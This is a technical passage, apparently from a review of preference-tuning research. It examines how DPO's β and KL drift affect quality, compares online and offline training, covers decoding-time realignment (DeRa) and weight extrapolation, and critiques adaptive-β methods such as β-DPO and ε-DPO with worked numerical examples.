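The most detailed study of drift and quality in DPO is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024). Rafailov and one of the other researchers also worked on the original DPO paper. The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs, and compared DPO with two other losses, IPO and SLiC. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which falls to zero for a pair once βΔ reaches 1.

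The researchers trained models for one epoch in each of 63 settings, using seven values of β for each combination of loss and model size. They measured KL and win rate at the end of training and at four intermediate checkpoints. GPT-4 Turbo judged the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts against the human-written ones. With so few posts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the pattern across runs is more reliable than any one comparison.

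For all three losses, win rate rose with KL up to a point and then fell. A smaller β led to a higher KL at the end of training, consistent with the usual interpretation of β.

At the same β, the 1B model reached a much higher KL than the larger models and got worse almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimization, and with IPO it showed little or none. IPO ended at a lower KL than DPO for the same β, which may explain part of its advantage.

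In the runs with small β, quality usually peaked within the first quarter of the epoch, then declined while KL kept rising. At 128 pairs per step, an epoch takes about 719 steps, so a quarter is about 180 steps, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 150. These runs were therefore at their best soon after reaching the full learning rate, and keeping only the final model would have missed the peak.

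Penalizing length didn't stop the 2.8B model from overoptimizing, and the researchers suspect it may even have made the overoptimization worse. Long summaries are therefore probably not the only problem at high KL.

### The fitted curve

To describe the hump, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues borrowed a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had introduced for RLHF in 2023:

R(d) = d(a − b log d), with d = √KL.

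The constants a and b are fitted to the data. The paper calls them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the one in the DPO loss. R is zero when the KL is zero, so it can be read as the gain over the SFT model. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the derivative, a − b − b log d, is zero.

If the formula holds, overshooting the peak moderately loses little of the gain. The formula gives 92% of the maximum gain at twice the KL at the peak, 61% at four times, and none at about 7.4 times.

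The formula fits the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL fits about as well as the formula. The data therefore support win rates that rise and then fall as √KL increases, but don't favor this formula over the quadratic in √KL.

Win rate showed the same rise and fall when the researchers plotted it against the square root of the approximate forward KL. The chosen responses became less likely while quality was still improving, as in Song and colleagues' simulation.

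### Why a small beta might amplify errors

An appendix to the study suggests a mechanism that works token by token. It treats the trained policy as if it estimated the value of continuing a response with each possible token. The value of the unfinished response is then

V = β log Σ π_ref(token) exp(value of token/β).

With a large β, V is close to the average value under the reference. As β shrinks, V approaches the value of the token with the highest estimated value, even if the reference rarely produces that token. Suppose every token has a true value of 0, but the policy overrates one by 1, and the reference gives that token a probability of 1%. V should be 0, but it is 0.02 with β = 1, 0.54 with β = 0.1 and 0.95 with β = 0.01. At small β, nearly the whole error passes back to the text before the token.

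This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly. In a toy experiment, a small network chose among three actions at each step after training on three demonstrations and a single preference. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a large share of the probability to sequences outside the data. The shift was similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, and repeated runs varied a lot, so the experiment doesn't show that a small β makes it worse.

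### What later work adds

The Pythia models were small, and the researchers lacked the computing power to test larger ones. They also found similar humps with Gemma 2 2B on the Anthropic dialogues. Nobody seems to have repeated the full sweep on a large recent model, so the evidence from newer work is more scattered.

The best recent measurements of realized KL come from Kruzhilov. In the UltraFeedback comparison described earlier, the model that drifted further from the reference model performed worse. This is consistent with quality rising and then falling as KL increases, but two settings aren't enough to locate the peak.

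Wu and colleagues report that the win rate of their own method, which builds on SimPO, fell only modestly as KL grew across four checkpoints. This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, since the method's loss differs from DPO's, but it suggests that the decline is steeper for some methods than for others.

Agents that call tools can fail more abruptly. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tried 16 combinations of β, learning rate and number of steps on a customer-service benchmark. One setting improved the scores for airline, retail and banking tasks. Another cut the banking score to 0.01, and a third made the model forget airline and retail skills. In these runs, a positive log-ratio on the chosen responses was a better sign of a good checkpoint than the margin or ranking accuracy. This contrasts with the summarization result,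 where quality improved as this log-ratio fell. This may be because a tool call has few correct forms, so making one less likely does more damage than making one of many good summaries less likely.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) similarly found that DPO at low β often broke the required output format on unfamiliar inputs. An online method, which generates its own responses during training and received a penalty for every malformed one, kept to the format.

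Drift can also erase abilities unrelated to the preference data. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and found that KL from the base model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting with either method. Its clearest evidence comes from a toy task with images of digits. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and the loss of other skills in language models, so KL accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation, and a larger KL didn't always mean more forgetting. Neither result is about DPO, but together they suggest that a high KL is a reason to test other skills, not proof of damage.

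### Offline and online training at equal KL

If drift is harmful, a good method should gain as much quality as possible for each nat of drift. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares methods on this basis. The offline runs used a fixed set of pairs. The online runs used new pairs sampled from the current policy and labeled by a preference model trained on that same fixed set.

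Both used the IPO loss, so the comparison isolates the source of the responses. (The paper prints the target margin as β/2. With that target, a larger β would let the policy drift further from the reference model, which contradicts both the paper's own description of β and the standard IPO target.) The policies were T5 models with 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, rather than people, labelled the data and scored the results. The researchers estimated KL from one response to each of 256 prompts.

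On all four datasets, quality rose and then fell as KL increased, for both online and offline training. At the same KL, the online runs were generally better, and their peak quality was higher. The gap was widest for summarization and helpful dialogue. Poor tuning of the offline method is an unlikely explanation, because the offline results pooled several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, while the online runs used a single setting.

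To look for the cause, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on them. This helped little except on the Chatbot Arena data, even though the offline run saw exactly the same responses. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, and slight shuffling did no harm. The important factor seems to be that each pair comes from a policy close to the current one.

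Training offline on pairs from the final online policy barely improved on the SFT model, even though that policy had a very high win rate. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better. Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly.

These experiments didn't use the DPO loss, though the researchers expect similar results with it. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes the gap to regularization that uses only dataset responses. It proposes weighting each response by how likely the current policy is to generate it. These weights can vary enormously for long responses, which makes training noisy.

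### Equal beta is not equal KL

In the summarization runs, final KL at the same β differed across model sizes and losses, and KL kept rising within a run while β stayed fixed. These results don't support Lambert's suggestion that direct alignment methods let one use fixed KL distances, which would make overoptimization easier to manage.

This is a problem for papers that compare a new method with DPO at the same β. Suppose both methods follow the fitted curve above exactly, with a maximum gain of 20 points at 40 nats. If DPO stops at 10 nats and the new method at 20, the new method scores about 2 points higher, but DPO could have made the same gain with a smaller β or a longer run. If DPO stops at 160 nats and the new method at 80, the new method scores 6 points higher, but DPO could have matched it with a larger β.

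*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* illustrates this ambiguity. It compares DPO with variants of DPO at identical hyperparameters and finds that one added component produces a larger KL, which it interprets as more efficient learning. The component may well help, but a DPO run with an equally large KL would be a fairer baseline.

A better comparison varies β and training length for each method and plots quality against KL measured on the policy's own samples. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares methods this way across several values of β. A method has a better tradeoff if it scores higher at the same KL over a range of KL values, rather than only reaching a different point on the same curve.

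Measured KL distances are comparable only if the prompts, sampling temperature and length limit match and the models share the same reference, since distances from different SFT models are hard to compare. A method that produces longer answers can have a higher KL than another method per response but the same KL per token, so it's worth plotting both.

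## Can the strength of the constraint be changed after training?

The strength of the constraint can be changed to some extent after training. A short formula uses the reference model and one trained policy to approximate the policy that a different β would have produced. It works best for strengthening the constraint, where the result lies between the reference and the trained model. Weakening the constraint requires extrapolating past the trained model, which has improved some chat models considerably but can also produce incoherent text. The result may also differ from a model actually trained with a smaller β.

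Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced the method, known as DeRa, in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who swept β on Mistral and Tülu. DeRa changes only decoding, the step in which a model generates text.

### Why one trained policy can stand in for others

The optimal policy for strength β is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). Dividing it by π_ref leaves exp(r/β), up to a constant for each prompt. Raising this to a power λ gives exp(λr/β), and multiplying by π_ref again gives

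π_ref^(1−λ) × π_θ^λ ∝ π_ref × exp(r/(β/λ)),

where π_θ is the trained policy, assumed to be optimal for β. The right-hand side is the optimal policy for strength β/λ. The left-hand side contains no reward, so anyone with the two models can compute it.

The mixture is the reference model at λ = 0 and the trained policy at λ = 1. For a policy trained with β = 0.1, λ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 0.2, and λ = 2 corresponds to β = 0.05. The mixture also multiplies every margin Δ by λ.

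### Mixing one token at a time

Sampling from this mixture would require a sum over all possible responses, so DeRa mixes the two models' predictions for each token instead. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Multiplying powers of probabilities is equivalent to adding weighted logits, so the next token comes from

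softmax(λ × policy logits + (1 − λ) × reference logits).

Suppose the prompt is "The sky is" and there are three candidates for the next word.

| Next word | Reference, λ = 0 (%) | λ = 0.5 (%) | Trained policy, λ = 1 (%) | λ = 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 70.0 | 61.4 | 50.0 | 18.7 |
| clear | 29.0 | 35.3 | 40.0 | 28.9 |
| azure | 1.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 52.4 |

Log-probabilities can serve as the logits here because adding a constant to every logit does not change their softmax. At λ = 2, the score for "azure" is 2 × ln 0.10 − ln 0.01 = 0. The same calculation gives −1.03 for "blue" and −0.59 for "clear", and the softmax of these three scores gives the last column.

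Training made "azure" ten times as likely, but its probability under the trained policy is still only 10%. At λ = 2 it becomes the most likely word, and at λ = 5 its probability is 99.8%. Extrapolation amplifies the ratio between the two models' probabilities, so a word that was very rare under the reference model can become the most likely choice.

The token-by-token version is an approximation because it normalizes the probabilities at every step, while the exact mixture normalizes once over whole responses. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) calls these the local and global products of experts, respectively. Only the global product takes into account the possible continuations after each word.

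For example, suppose the reference and the trained policy both start a response with A or B equally often, and have the same probabilities for everything that follows A. Two endings can follow B. Their probabilities are 50% each under the reference, and 90% and 10% under the trained policy. DeRa starts with B half the time whatever the value of λ. The exact mixture starts with B 47% of the time at λ = 0.5, 62% at λ = 2 and 90% at λ = 5. The share rises because a weaker constraint gives more weight to the ending that training made more likely, which can only follow B. The error is small for interpolation and grows quickly beyond λ = 1.

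*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes a way to get closer to a mixture over whole responses. The method generates many partial responses in parallel and repeatedly replaces the less promising ones with copies of the others. The estimates converge on the exact mixture as the number of samples grows, but each response takes many times more computation to generate.

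### How well it matches retrained models

Liu and colleagues first tested DeRa on a task with a known reward. They trained T5-small to write summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, using PPO with β = 0.1. Across different values of λ, DeRa and models retrained at the corresponding β produced summaries with similar rewards and lengths. Summary quality fell for both as λ rose, so DeRa also reproduced the harm from overoptimizing a poor reward.

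A more realistic test used Reddit summaries, the larger T5-Large and a learned reward. The researchers trained one policy with reinforcement learning at β = 0.1 and varied λ from 0.5 to 10, equivalent to β from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2, a larger Google model, compared summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa's win rates generally agreed with those of the retrained models, even for λ above 1. Both sets of win rates indicated that β = 0.1 was too large.

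DeRa matched the retrained models less closely on another measure, the share of labeled pairs in which a model gives the preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token. The gap was small at low λ but widened as λ grew. Similar win rates therefore don't show that two models have similar distributions.

The researchers repeated the summarization test with DPO, again at β = 0.1. DeRa indicated that a larger β would be better, the opposite of its result for reinforcement learning. For DPO, they claim only that the realigned and retrained models' performance is correlated.

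The most precise test of interpolation comes from image generation. In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many steps. They trained the image model SDXL at six values of β from 500 to 10,000, then used the models trained at smaller β to imitate those trained at larger β. They scored the results on 500 prompts with PickScore, a reward model for images. Over the 15 possible pairs of models, the average error was 0.00036, about a quarter of the standard deviation they report for the scores, so the match is good but less exact than the error alone makes it look.

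Interpolation can also undo some of the drift that the DPO loss fails to prevent. In an earlier example, a policy produced an unlabeled response C half the time, although the reference produced it only once in a million times. Interpolating over whole responses at λ = 0.5 cuts C to about 0.1% of the output. The preferred response A is then three times as likely as B, down from nine times. At λ = 2, nearly all the output would be C.

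### Where extrapolation fails

Liu and colleagues found clear failures at large λ. Zephyr-7B gave instructions for making a fake credit card at λ = 0 but refused at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still refused, but its words began to run together. In another test, PaLM 2 had to turn lists of arguments into prose without adding any claims. It invented less at λ = 2, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters.

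Manujith and colleagues also saw images deteriorate beyond λ = 1. They suggest that extrapolation can make the variance of a denoising step invalid. However, their main derivation gives both models the same variance, which mixing then leaves unchanged for any λ. The images more likely deteriorate because extrapolation pushes the average prediction outside the range between the two models.

Moderate extrapolation has worked better on some larger chat models. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied DeRa at λ = 2 to four models trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. They used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, so the AlpacaEval 2 scores below aren't comparable with official ones. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests.

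| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO (%) | AlpacaEval 2, DeRa (%) | Arena-Hard, DPO (%) | Arena-Hard, DeRa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.4 | 4.5 | 15.6 | 9.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.4 | 4.5 | 11.6 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.2 | 28.6 | 26.2 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.2 | 36.5 | 45.5 | 58.0 |

Both larger models improved on both benchmarks, while the smaller ones mostly got worse. On AlpacaEval, the paper gives the two small models the same raw win rate and the same length-controlled win rate under DeRa, so one pair of figures may be a copying error. Both small models also lost points on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, so some of the deterioration is probably real.

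### Does a larger λ really mean a smaller beta?

The large gains for Qwen2.5-7B don't show that a smaller β would have been better. The DPO scores in the table match those that Zhu, Xie and colleagues report elsewhere for a run with β = 0.01, so λ = 2 should imitate β = 0.005. When they trained a model at β = 0.005 with the same learning rate, it scored 26.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and 46.7% on Arena-Hard, barely better than the original DPO model. DeRa scored 9.6 and 11.3 points higher than this retrained model. They don't discuss the difference, but it is strong evidence that λ = 2 did something other than halve β in this case.

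The likely reason is that DPO had not reached the optimum for its nominal β. In the earlier example of a 90% preference, the best margin was 22 at β = 0.1, so it would be 44 at β = 0.05, and doubling λ would turn the optimal policy for β = 0.1 into the one for β = 0.05. But if training at β = 0.1 stops at a margin of 5, DeRa at λ = 2 gives a margin of 10, while a new run at β = 0.05 might again stop near 5. As discussed earlier, changing β has little effect with AdamW when few pairs have saturated.

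The formula still holds in a narrower sense, because every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. DeRa therefore always gives the optimum for β/λ under that reward, apart from the token-level approximation. It is doubtful, though, that a second training run would learn the same reward and fit it equally well.

If a DPO run stops early, raising λ may act more like further training than like a smaller β. This is an analogy with reinforcement learning, where *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of logit extrapolation between two checkpoints of one run to predict the effect of more training. The extrapolated model averaged 46.7% on mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 44.8% for actual training. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) instead fits a trend to the weights of all the saved checkpoints, which should make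 the prediction less sensitive to noise in any one of them.

### Mixing weights instead of logits

DeRa roughly doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, because both models have to process every token. A cheaper alternative is to interpolate their weights once and run the resulting single model:

θ_mixed = θ_ref + λ(θ_trained − θ_ref).

The idea comes from *Rewarded soups* (2023), which mixes the weights of models trained on different rewards. If training changed the weights only slightly, the logits change almost linearly with the mixing proportion, so the mixed model behaves much like DeRa. For larger changes, the two methods can give different results. Liu and colleagues compared them on Zephyr-7B and found that mixing weights worked but gave lower MT-Bench scores than mixing logits.

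In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) extrapolated the weights of twelve public chat models, using a separate reward model to choose a λ between 1.1 and 1.5 for each. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose for all twelve, by 0.3 to 4.5 points. Many of the individual gains are small enough to be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain gains in every model.

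Zheng and colleagues' most informative experiment varied the amount of DPO training. A model trained on 20% of the preference data scored 12.9%, and extrapolation raised this to 21.3%. The model trained on all the data scored 17.3% before extrapolation and 20.2% after. These results support the view that extrapolation partly makes up for unfinished training. Zheng and colleagues also warn that extrapolation amplifies unwanted tendencies learned in training, such as writing long answers.

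A third option is to train a new model to imitate the mixed predictions, which takes extra training but leaves only one model to run. Zhu, Xie and colleagues did this in 200 training steps with a small reasoning model and a version of it that had received further reinforcement learning. As λ rose from 0.5 to 10, solutions to a set of 500 mathematics problems steadily shortened from about 3,700 to 2,700 tokens. Accuracy peaked at 85.2% with λ = 1.5 and fell to 81.6% with λ = 10.

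### Using DeRa to choose beta

The best use of DeRa is probably to find values of β worth a full training run. Liu and colleagues did this with Zephyr-7B, varying λ from 0 to 2, and found that MT-Bench scores at λ = 0.5 were close to the peak. They suspected that a stronger constraint would also preserve more of the SFT model's mathematical ability, so they retrained the model at β = 0.2. It scored 7.23 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the original at β = 0.1. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it scored 30.0%, compared with 12.7% for the original and 36.5% for the SFT model. The gain on GSM8K is large and the loss on MT-Bench is small, though the comparison uses only one retrained model.

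The best λ can also vary by task. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, trained one added layer with DPO so that one model could produce both sets of logits. Generation still needs extra memory because the model keeps separate intermediate results for the two paths. As λ rose from 0 to 2, Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score fell from 82.2% to 65.5%, while its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 56.4% to 61.1%. Llama-3.1-8B scored highest on GSM8K at λ = 1. A user could therefore run one model with a smaller λ for mathematics than for general chat, without training a second model.

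Interpolation is more reliable than extrapolation, so it makes sense to train at the smallest β that still gives a stable model and then try values of λ below 1. If a larger λ looks better, a short retraining run can check whether reducing β gives the same gain. A sweep over λ can't replace the search for a learning rate. In the full DPO runs by Zhu, Xie and colleagues at β = 0.005, raising the learning rate tenfold cut Qwen2.5-7B's Arena-Hard score from 46.7% to 9.7%, a drop that could not have been foreseen by mixing the model trained at the lower rate with its reference.

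Lee and colleagues use the same identity during training to estimate how a slightly different β would affect each preference pair, without training another model.

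## Should beta change from batch to batch or from pair to pair?

The published evidence doesn't yet show that a changing β beats a well-tuned constant one. Several methods that vary β have raised benchmark scores, but in each comparison the gain could have another explanation, such as a weak baseline, extra information about the pairs or a gradual fall in β over the whole run. The methods can also change β in opposite directions on the same preference pair, as β-DPO and ε-DPO do.

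### The experiment behind β-DPO

One argument for varying β is that the best constant value depends on the preference data. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models on two versions of the Anthropic dialogues. One version kept the original pairs, whose replies are often similar in quality. For the other, they replaced every rejected reply with one from an SFT version of Pythia-2.8B, which widened the gap in quality.

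On the original pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the 1.4B model's win rate against the chosen replies from about 42% to 33%, as judged by GPT-4. On the wide-gap pairs, a larger β tended to help. Wu, Xie and colleagues conclude that close pairs are informative and should get a small β, which allows large updates, while a small β on wide-gap pairs leads to overfitting.

This is good evidence that one β doesn't suit every dataset, but weaker evidence that the quality gap is the reason. In the wide-gap data, the chosen and rejected replies come from different models, so the policy could learn to tell them apart by style alone. Varying the gap among replies from a single model would separate the two explanations. The result also doesn't show that β should vary within a dataset, since it is equally consistent with using a different constant β for each dataset.

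### How β-DPO sets beta

β-DPO judges how far apart two responses are by their implicit-reward margin, M = β₀Δ, where β₀ is a base value, usually 0.1. For each batch it sets

β_batch = β₀ × [1 + α(average M − M₀)].

The factor α controls how strongly β responds to a batch's average margin. The threshold M₀ is a moving average of that margin over recent batches. At each step, M₀ becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the new batch average. A batch with wider margins than usual therefore gets a larger β.

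The method also samples only 80% of the pairs in each batch. It treats the margins as normally distributed around M₀ and favours pairs whose margins are close to M₀. Wu, Xie and colleagues regard pairs with very large positive margins as uninformative and pairs with very negative margins as possible labelling errors.

They tested the two parts separately on the Anthropic dialogues. The table shows win rates against the chosen replies.

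| Method | Pythia-410M (%) | Pythia-2.8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 26.2 | 51.5 |
| Changing β only | 27.2 | 55.2 |
| Filtering only | 29.0 | 53.4 |
| Both (β-DPO) | 30.2 | 57.1 |

Filtering accounts for most of the gain in the small model, while changing β accounts for most of the gain in the larger one. On AlpacaEval 2, β-DPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate from 40.4% to 43.4%. In summarization at a sampling temperature of 1, DPO's win rate fell to 25%, compared with 54% for β-DPO. That difference is much larger than the others, and Wu, Xie and colleagues attribute much of the benefit in summarization to filtering.

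Another of their tests suggests that these results are noisy. β-DPO's win rate was 55.6% with M₀ fixed at 5, 53.2% at 7 and 56.8% at 10, compared with 57.1% when M₀ followed the moving average. Nothing in the method explains why 7 should be worse than both 5 and 10, so differences of two or three points may well be chance. A fixed threshold of 10 should keep β below β₀ for nearly the whole run, because average margins rarely get that wide. It still scored almost as well as the moving average, which suggests that a lower β might explain some of the benefit.

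### Why the size of the batch matters

Averaging over a batch limits how much β varies. If M has a standard deviation of 2 across pairs, its average over 64 randomly chosen pairs has a standard deviation of 0.25. With α at 0.6, β then typically stays within about 15% of β₀. The moving average also keeps M₀ close to the current level of M, so β has no lasting tendency to rise or fall. It is hard to see why fluctuations this small would improve a model by several points.

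Graphics cards often can't hold a full batch, so the training code processes it in smaller groups called micro-batches. Lee and colleagues criticize β-DPO because its estimate depends strongly on the size of these groups. Under the same assumptions, the typical change in β is 60% with micro-batches of four pairs and 120% with single pairs. The same settings could therefore lead to quite different training on different hardware.

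Rho (2025) points out in *Margin Adaptive DPO* that the rule can make β negative. A negative β reverses the update, so training pushes the policy towards the rejected response. If margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, β is practically never negative for batches of 64, but it is negative for about 5% of micro-batches of four and 20% of single pairs.

This may explain why per-pair adjustment failed in Wu, Xie and colleagues' experiments. They mixed the original and wide-gap pairs in different proportions and compared a constant β with both versions of their rule.

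| Share of wide-gap pairs | Constant β (%) | β set per pair (%) | β set per batch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.2 | 49.2 | 57.7 |
| 40% | 29.2 | 16.8 | 34.9 |

When 40% of the pairs had a wide gap, setting β per pair scored 12 points lower than keeping it constant. Wu, Xie and colleagues found that it also spread the implicit-reward margins further apart, which they attribute to extreme values of β on outliers. Per-pair values also did worse than a constant in SimPO, even when a separate reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the margins. The AlpacaEval 2 score was 53.7% with a constant β, 49.1% with per-pair values and 54.9% with per-batch values. The poor per-pair results therefore don't come only from noise in the implicit reward.

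The constant β in the table is also a weak baseline at 40%. Wu, Xie and colleagues had already found that wide-gap pairs do better with a larger β, so a larger constant might have prevented much of the drop from 50% to 29%.

### How ε-DPO sets beta

Lee and colleagues nevertheless choose β separately for each pair. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates how the policy's preference on a pair would change if β were slightly smaller, β/(1 + ε), or slightly larger, β/(1 − ε), with ε around 0.01. It uses DeRa's formula to approximate the policy for each value. The logits for the smaller β are (1 + ε) times the policy's logits minus ε times the reference model's, and those for the larger β are (1 − ε) times the policy's logits plus ε times the reference model's.

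The method then compares the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses under the three policies. If the gap widens steadily as β falls, the method uses the smaller β for that pair in this update. If the gap widens steadily as β rises, the method uses the larger β. Otherwise β stays the same. After the update, the average of the β values used in the batch becomes the new baseline.

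For small ε, one can work out what this test measures. If DeRa mixed probabilities over whole responses, moving to the smaller β would widen the gap by εΔ, and the test would only check whether the margin is positive. But the mixing happens token by token, so to first order the change is

ε × [Δ − (K_w − K_l)].

K_w is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions, summed over every token position in the chosen response. K_l is the same sum for the rejected response. β falls if Δ exceeds K_w − K_l and rises if Δ is smaller.

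This formula explains Lee and colleagues' finding that pairs whose gap widens with β have smaller margins on average. It also suggests that response length matters, which they don't discuss, since longer responses usually accumulate more KL. In the four examples they print, the method raises β whenever the chosen response is longer than the rejected one and lowers it whenever it is shorter. Two of the pairs for which it raises β have margins of 30.4 and −43.2. These four hand-picked examples match the formula but can't establish a general pattern.

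### Results and the KL frontier

Lee and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models on UltraFeedback prompts, with responses from the models themselves. They followed the SimPO paper's recipe and took the DPO and SimPO scores from that paper.

| Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| Mistral-7B | SimPO | 32.1 | 21.0 |
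| Mistral-7B | ε-DPO | 35.6 | 17.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | SimPO | 44.7 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | ε-DPO | 46.4 | 36.7 |

The gains over DPO are large on AlpacaEval 2, but Mistral gained less than a point on Arena-Hard. The starting β of 0.01 was the best constant the SimPO paper found for DPO, so the baseline is stronger than DPO with an untuned β of 0.1. Lee and colleagues also searched four learning rates and three values of ε for their own method.

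The ε-DPO paper plots win rate against KL for Gemma-2-2B trained on the Anthropic dialogues at four values of β from 0.01 to 0.5. ε-DPO reached a higher peak win rate than DPO, but the paper doesn't claim a better result at every KL. ε-DPO also had a better tradeoff between quality and KL than TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training. The plot leaves out β-DPO, the method whose approach to β the paper criticizes most.

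### Per-pair control or a falling schedule?

At any one step, ε-DPO uses nearly the same β for every pair. With ε = 0.01, the largest and smallest β in a batch differ by only about 2%. The baseline β can change much more because the adjustments accumulate. If ε-DPO lowers β for 70% of pairs and raises it for 30%, the baseline falls by about 0.4% per step. Over the roughly 470 steps in an epoch of UltraFeedback, it drops from 0.01 to about 0.0016.

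ε-DPO may therefore work mainly as a schedule that lowers β for every pair as training goes on. Lee and colleagues found that a larger ε made KL and win rate rise faster within the epoch, as one would expect if β were falling faster. Early checkpoints did worse with a larger ε, perhaps because the policy was still too far from its optimum for DeRa's formula to be accurate.

One could test this explanation by recording the baseline β during an ε-DPO run, training a new model with the same sequence of values applied equally to every pair, and comparing the results. Lee and colleagues don't report such a run, so their scores can't show that adjusting β for each pair matters. A falling β would also go against the advice in *The Viscosity of Logic* not to lower β during training, although the evidence for that advice was weak.

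### Two pairs under both rules

Two example pairs show how much the two rules differ. One has a wide margin of Δ = 20 and the other a narrow margin of Δ = 1. With a base β of 0.1, their implicit-reward margins are 2 and 0.1. For β-DPO, let M₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.6. For ε-DPO, let ε = 0.01 and K_w − K_l = 3 for both pairs.

β-DPO's formula gives 0.1 × [1 + 0.6 × 1.5] = 0.19 for the wide pair and 0.1 × [1 − 0.6 × 0.4] = 0.076 for the narrow one. If the two pairs formed a batch, their average M would be 1.05 and both would get a β of 0.133. Under ε-DPO, the wide pair's margin exceeds 3, so its β falls to 0.099. The narrow pair's margin is less than 3, so its β rises to 0.101. The new baseline is the average, almost exactly 0.1.

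| Rule | β, wide pair | β, narrow pair | Gradient size, wide pair | Gradient size, narrow pair | Narrow divided by wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant β | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.048 | 4.0 |
| β-DPO's formula, per pair | 0.19 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.037 | 8.8 |
| β-DPO, per batch | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.009 | 0.062 | 7.1 |
| ε-DPO | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.012 | 0.048 | 4.0 |

The batch-level rule increases β because the wide pair raises the average margin. Wu, Xie and colleagues describe a larger β as more cautious, and it does shrink the wide pair's gradient. But it gives the narrow pair in the same batch a larger gradient than a constant β would. Rho also objects that one β is a poor compromise for a batch with mixed margins.

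### Why the papers disagree about per-pair control

The two papers changed β by very different amounts. β-DPO's formula moved β by 90% and 24% in the example, while ε-DPO moved it by 1%. Large per-pair changes failed and ε-DPO's small ones succeeded, but neither result shows how changes of the other size would perform.

Lee and colleagues suspect that β-DPO's per-pair version fails because it gives confusing examples too little gradient. This is only partly right for pairs that the policy already orders correctly. In the example, the narrow pair's gradient shrinks from 0.048 to 0.037, but the wide pair's shrinks much more, so the narrow pair gains relative influence. AdamW largely cancels the gradients' overall scale, so relative influence matters more than absolute size.

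The objection is stronger for pairs that the policy orders wrongly. With the same settings and a margin of −10, β-DPO's formula gives a β of 0.01 and cuts the pair's gradient by 93%. Below a margin of about −11.7, β turns negative. ε-DPO would usually raise β on such a pair, which would strengthen the correction.

When the policy disagrees with a label, the pair should get more weight if the label is correct and less if it is reversed. Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about making baguettes. The policy prefers the rejected reply by a wide margin, but that reply mentions a guide and doesn't supply one, so the label seems right and a low β would be a mistake.

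In another example from Lee and colleagues, about the singer Bessie Smith, the chosen reply only lists Wikipedia links and the label looks wrong. The margin is 88, so β-DPO would raise β. The pair is already saturated at that margin, so a larger β would weaken the gradient, whereas Lee and colleagues say it would strengthen the gradient on a bad label.

Wu, Xie and colleagues ran into the same ambiguity. Of the data filters they tried, dropping the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients helped most. These pairs have the smallest margins, and the researchers suspect that many have reversed labels. If so, the pairs that β-DPO treats as most informative are also the most likely to be mislabeled, and the policy's margin can't distinguish informative pairs from mislabeled ones.

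### Using a reward model

Rho uses a separate reward model to judge each pair. The method, Margin Adaptive DPO, keeps β constant and multiplies the loss by a weight w:

L = −w log σ(βΔ), with w = σ(ch)/σ(h).

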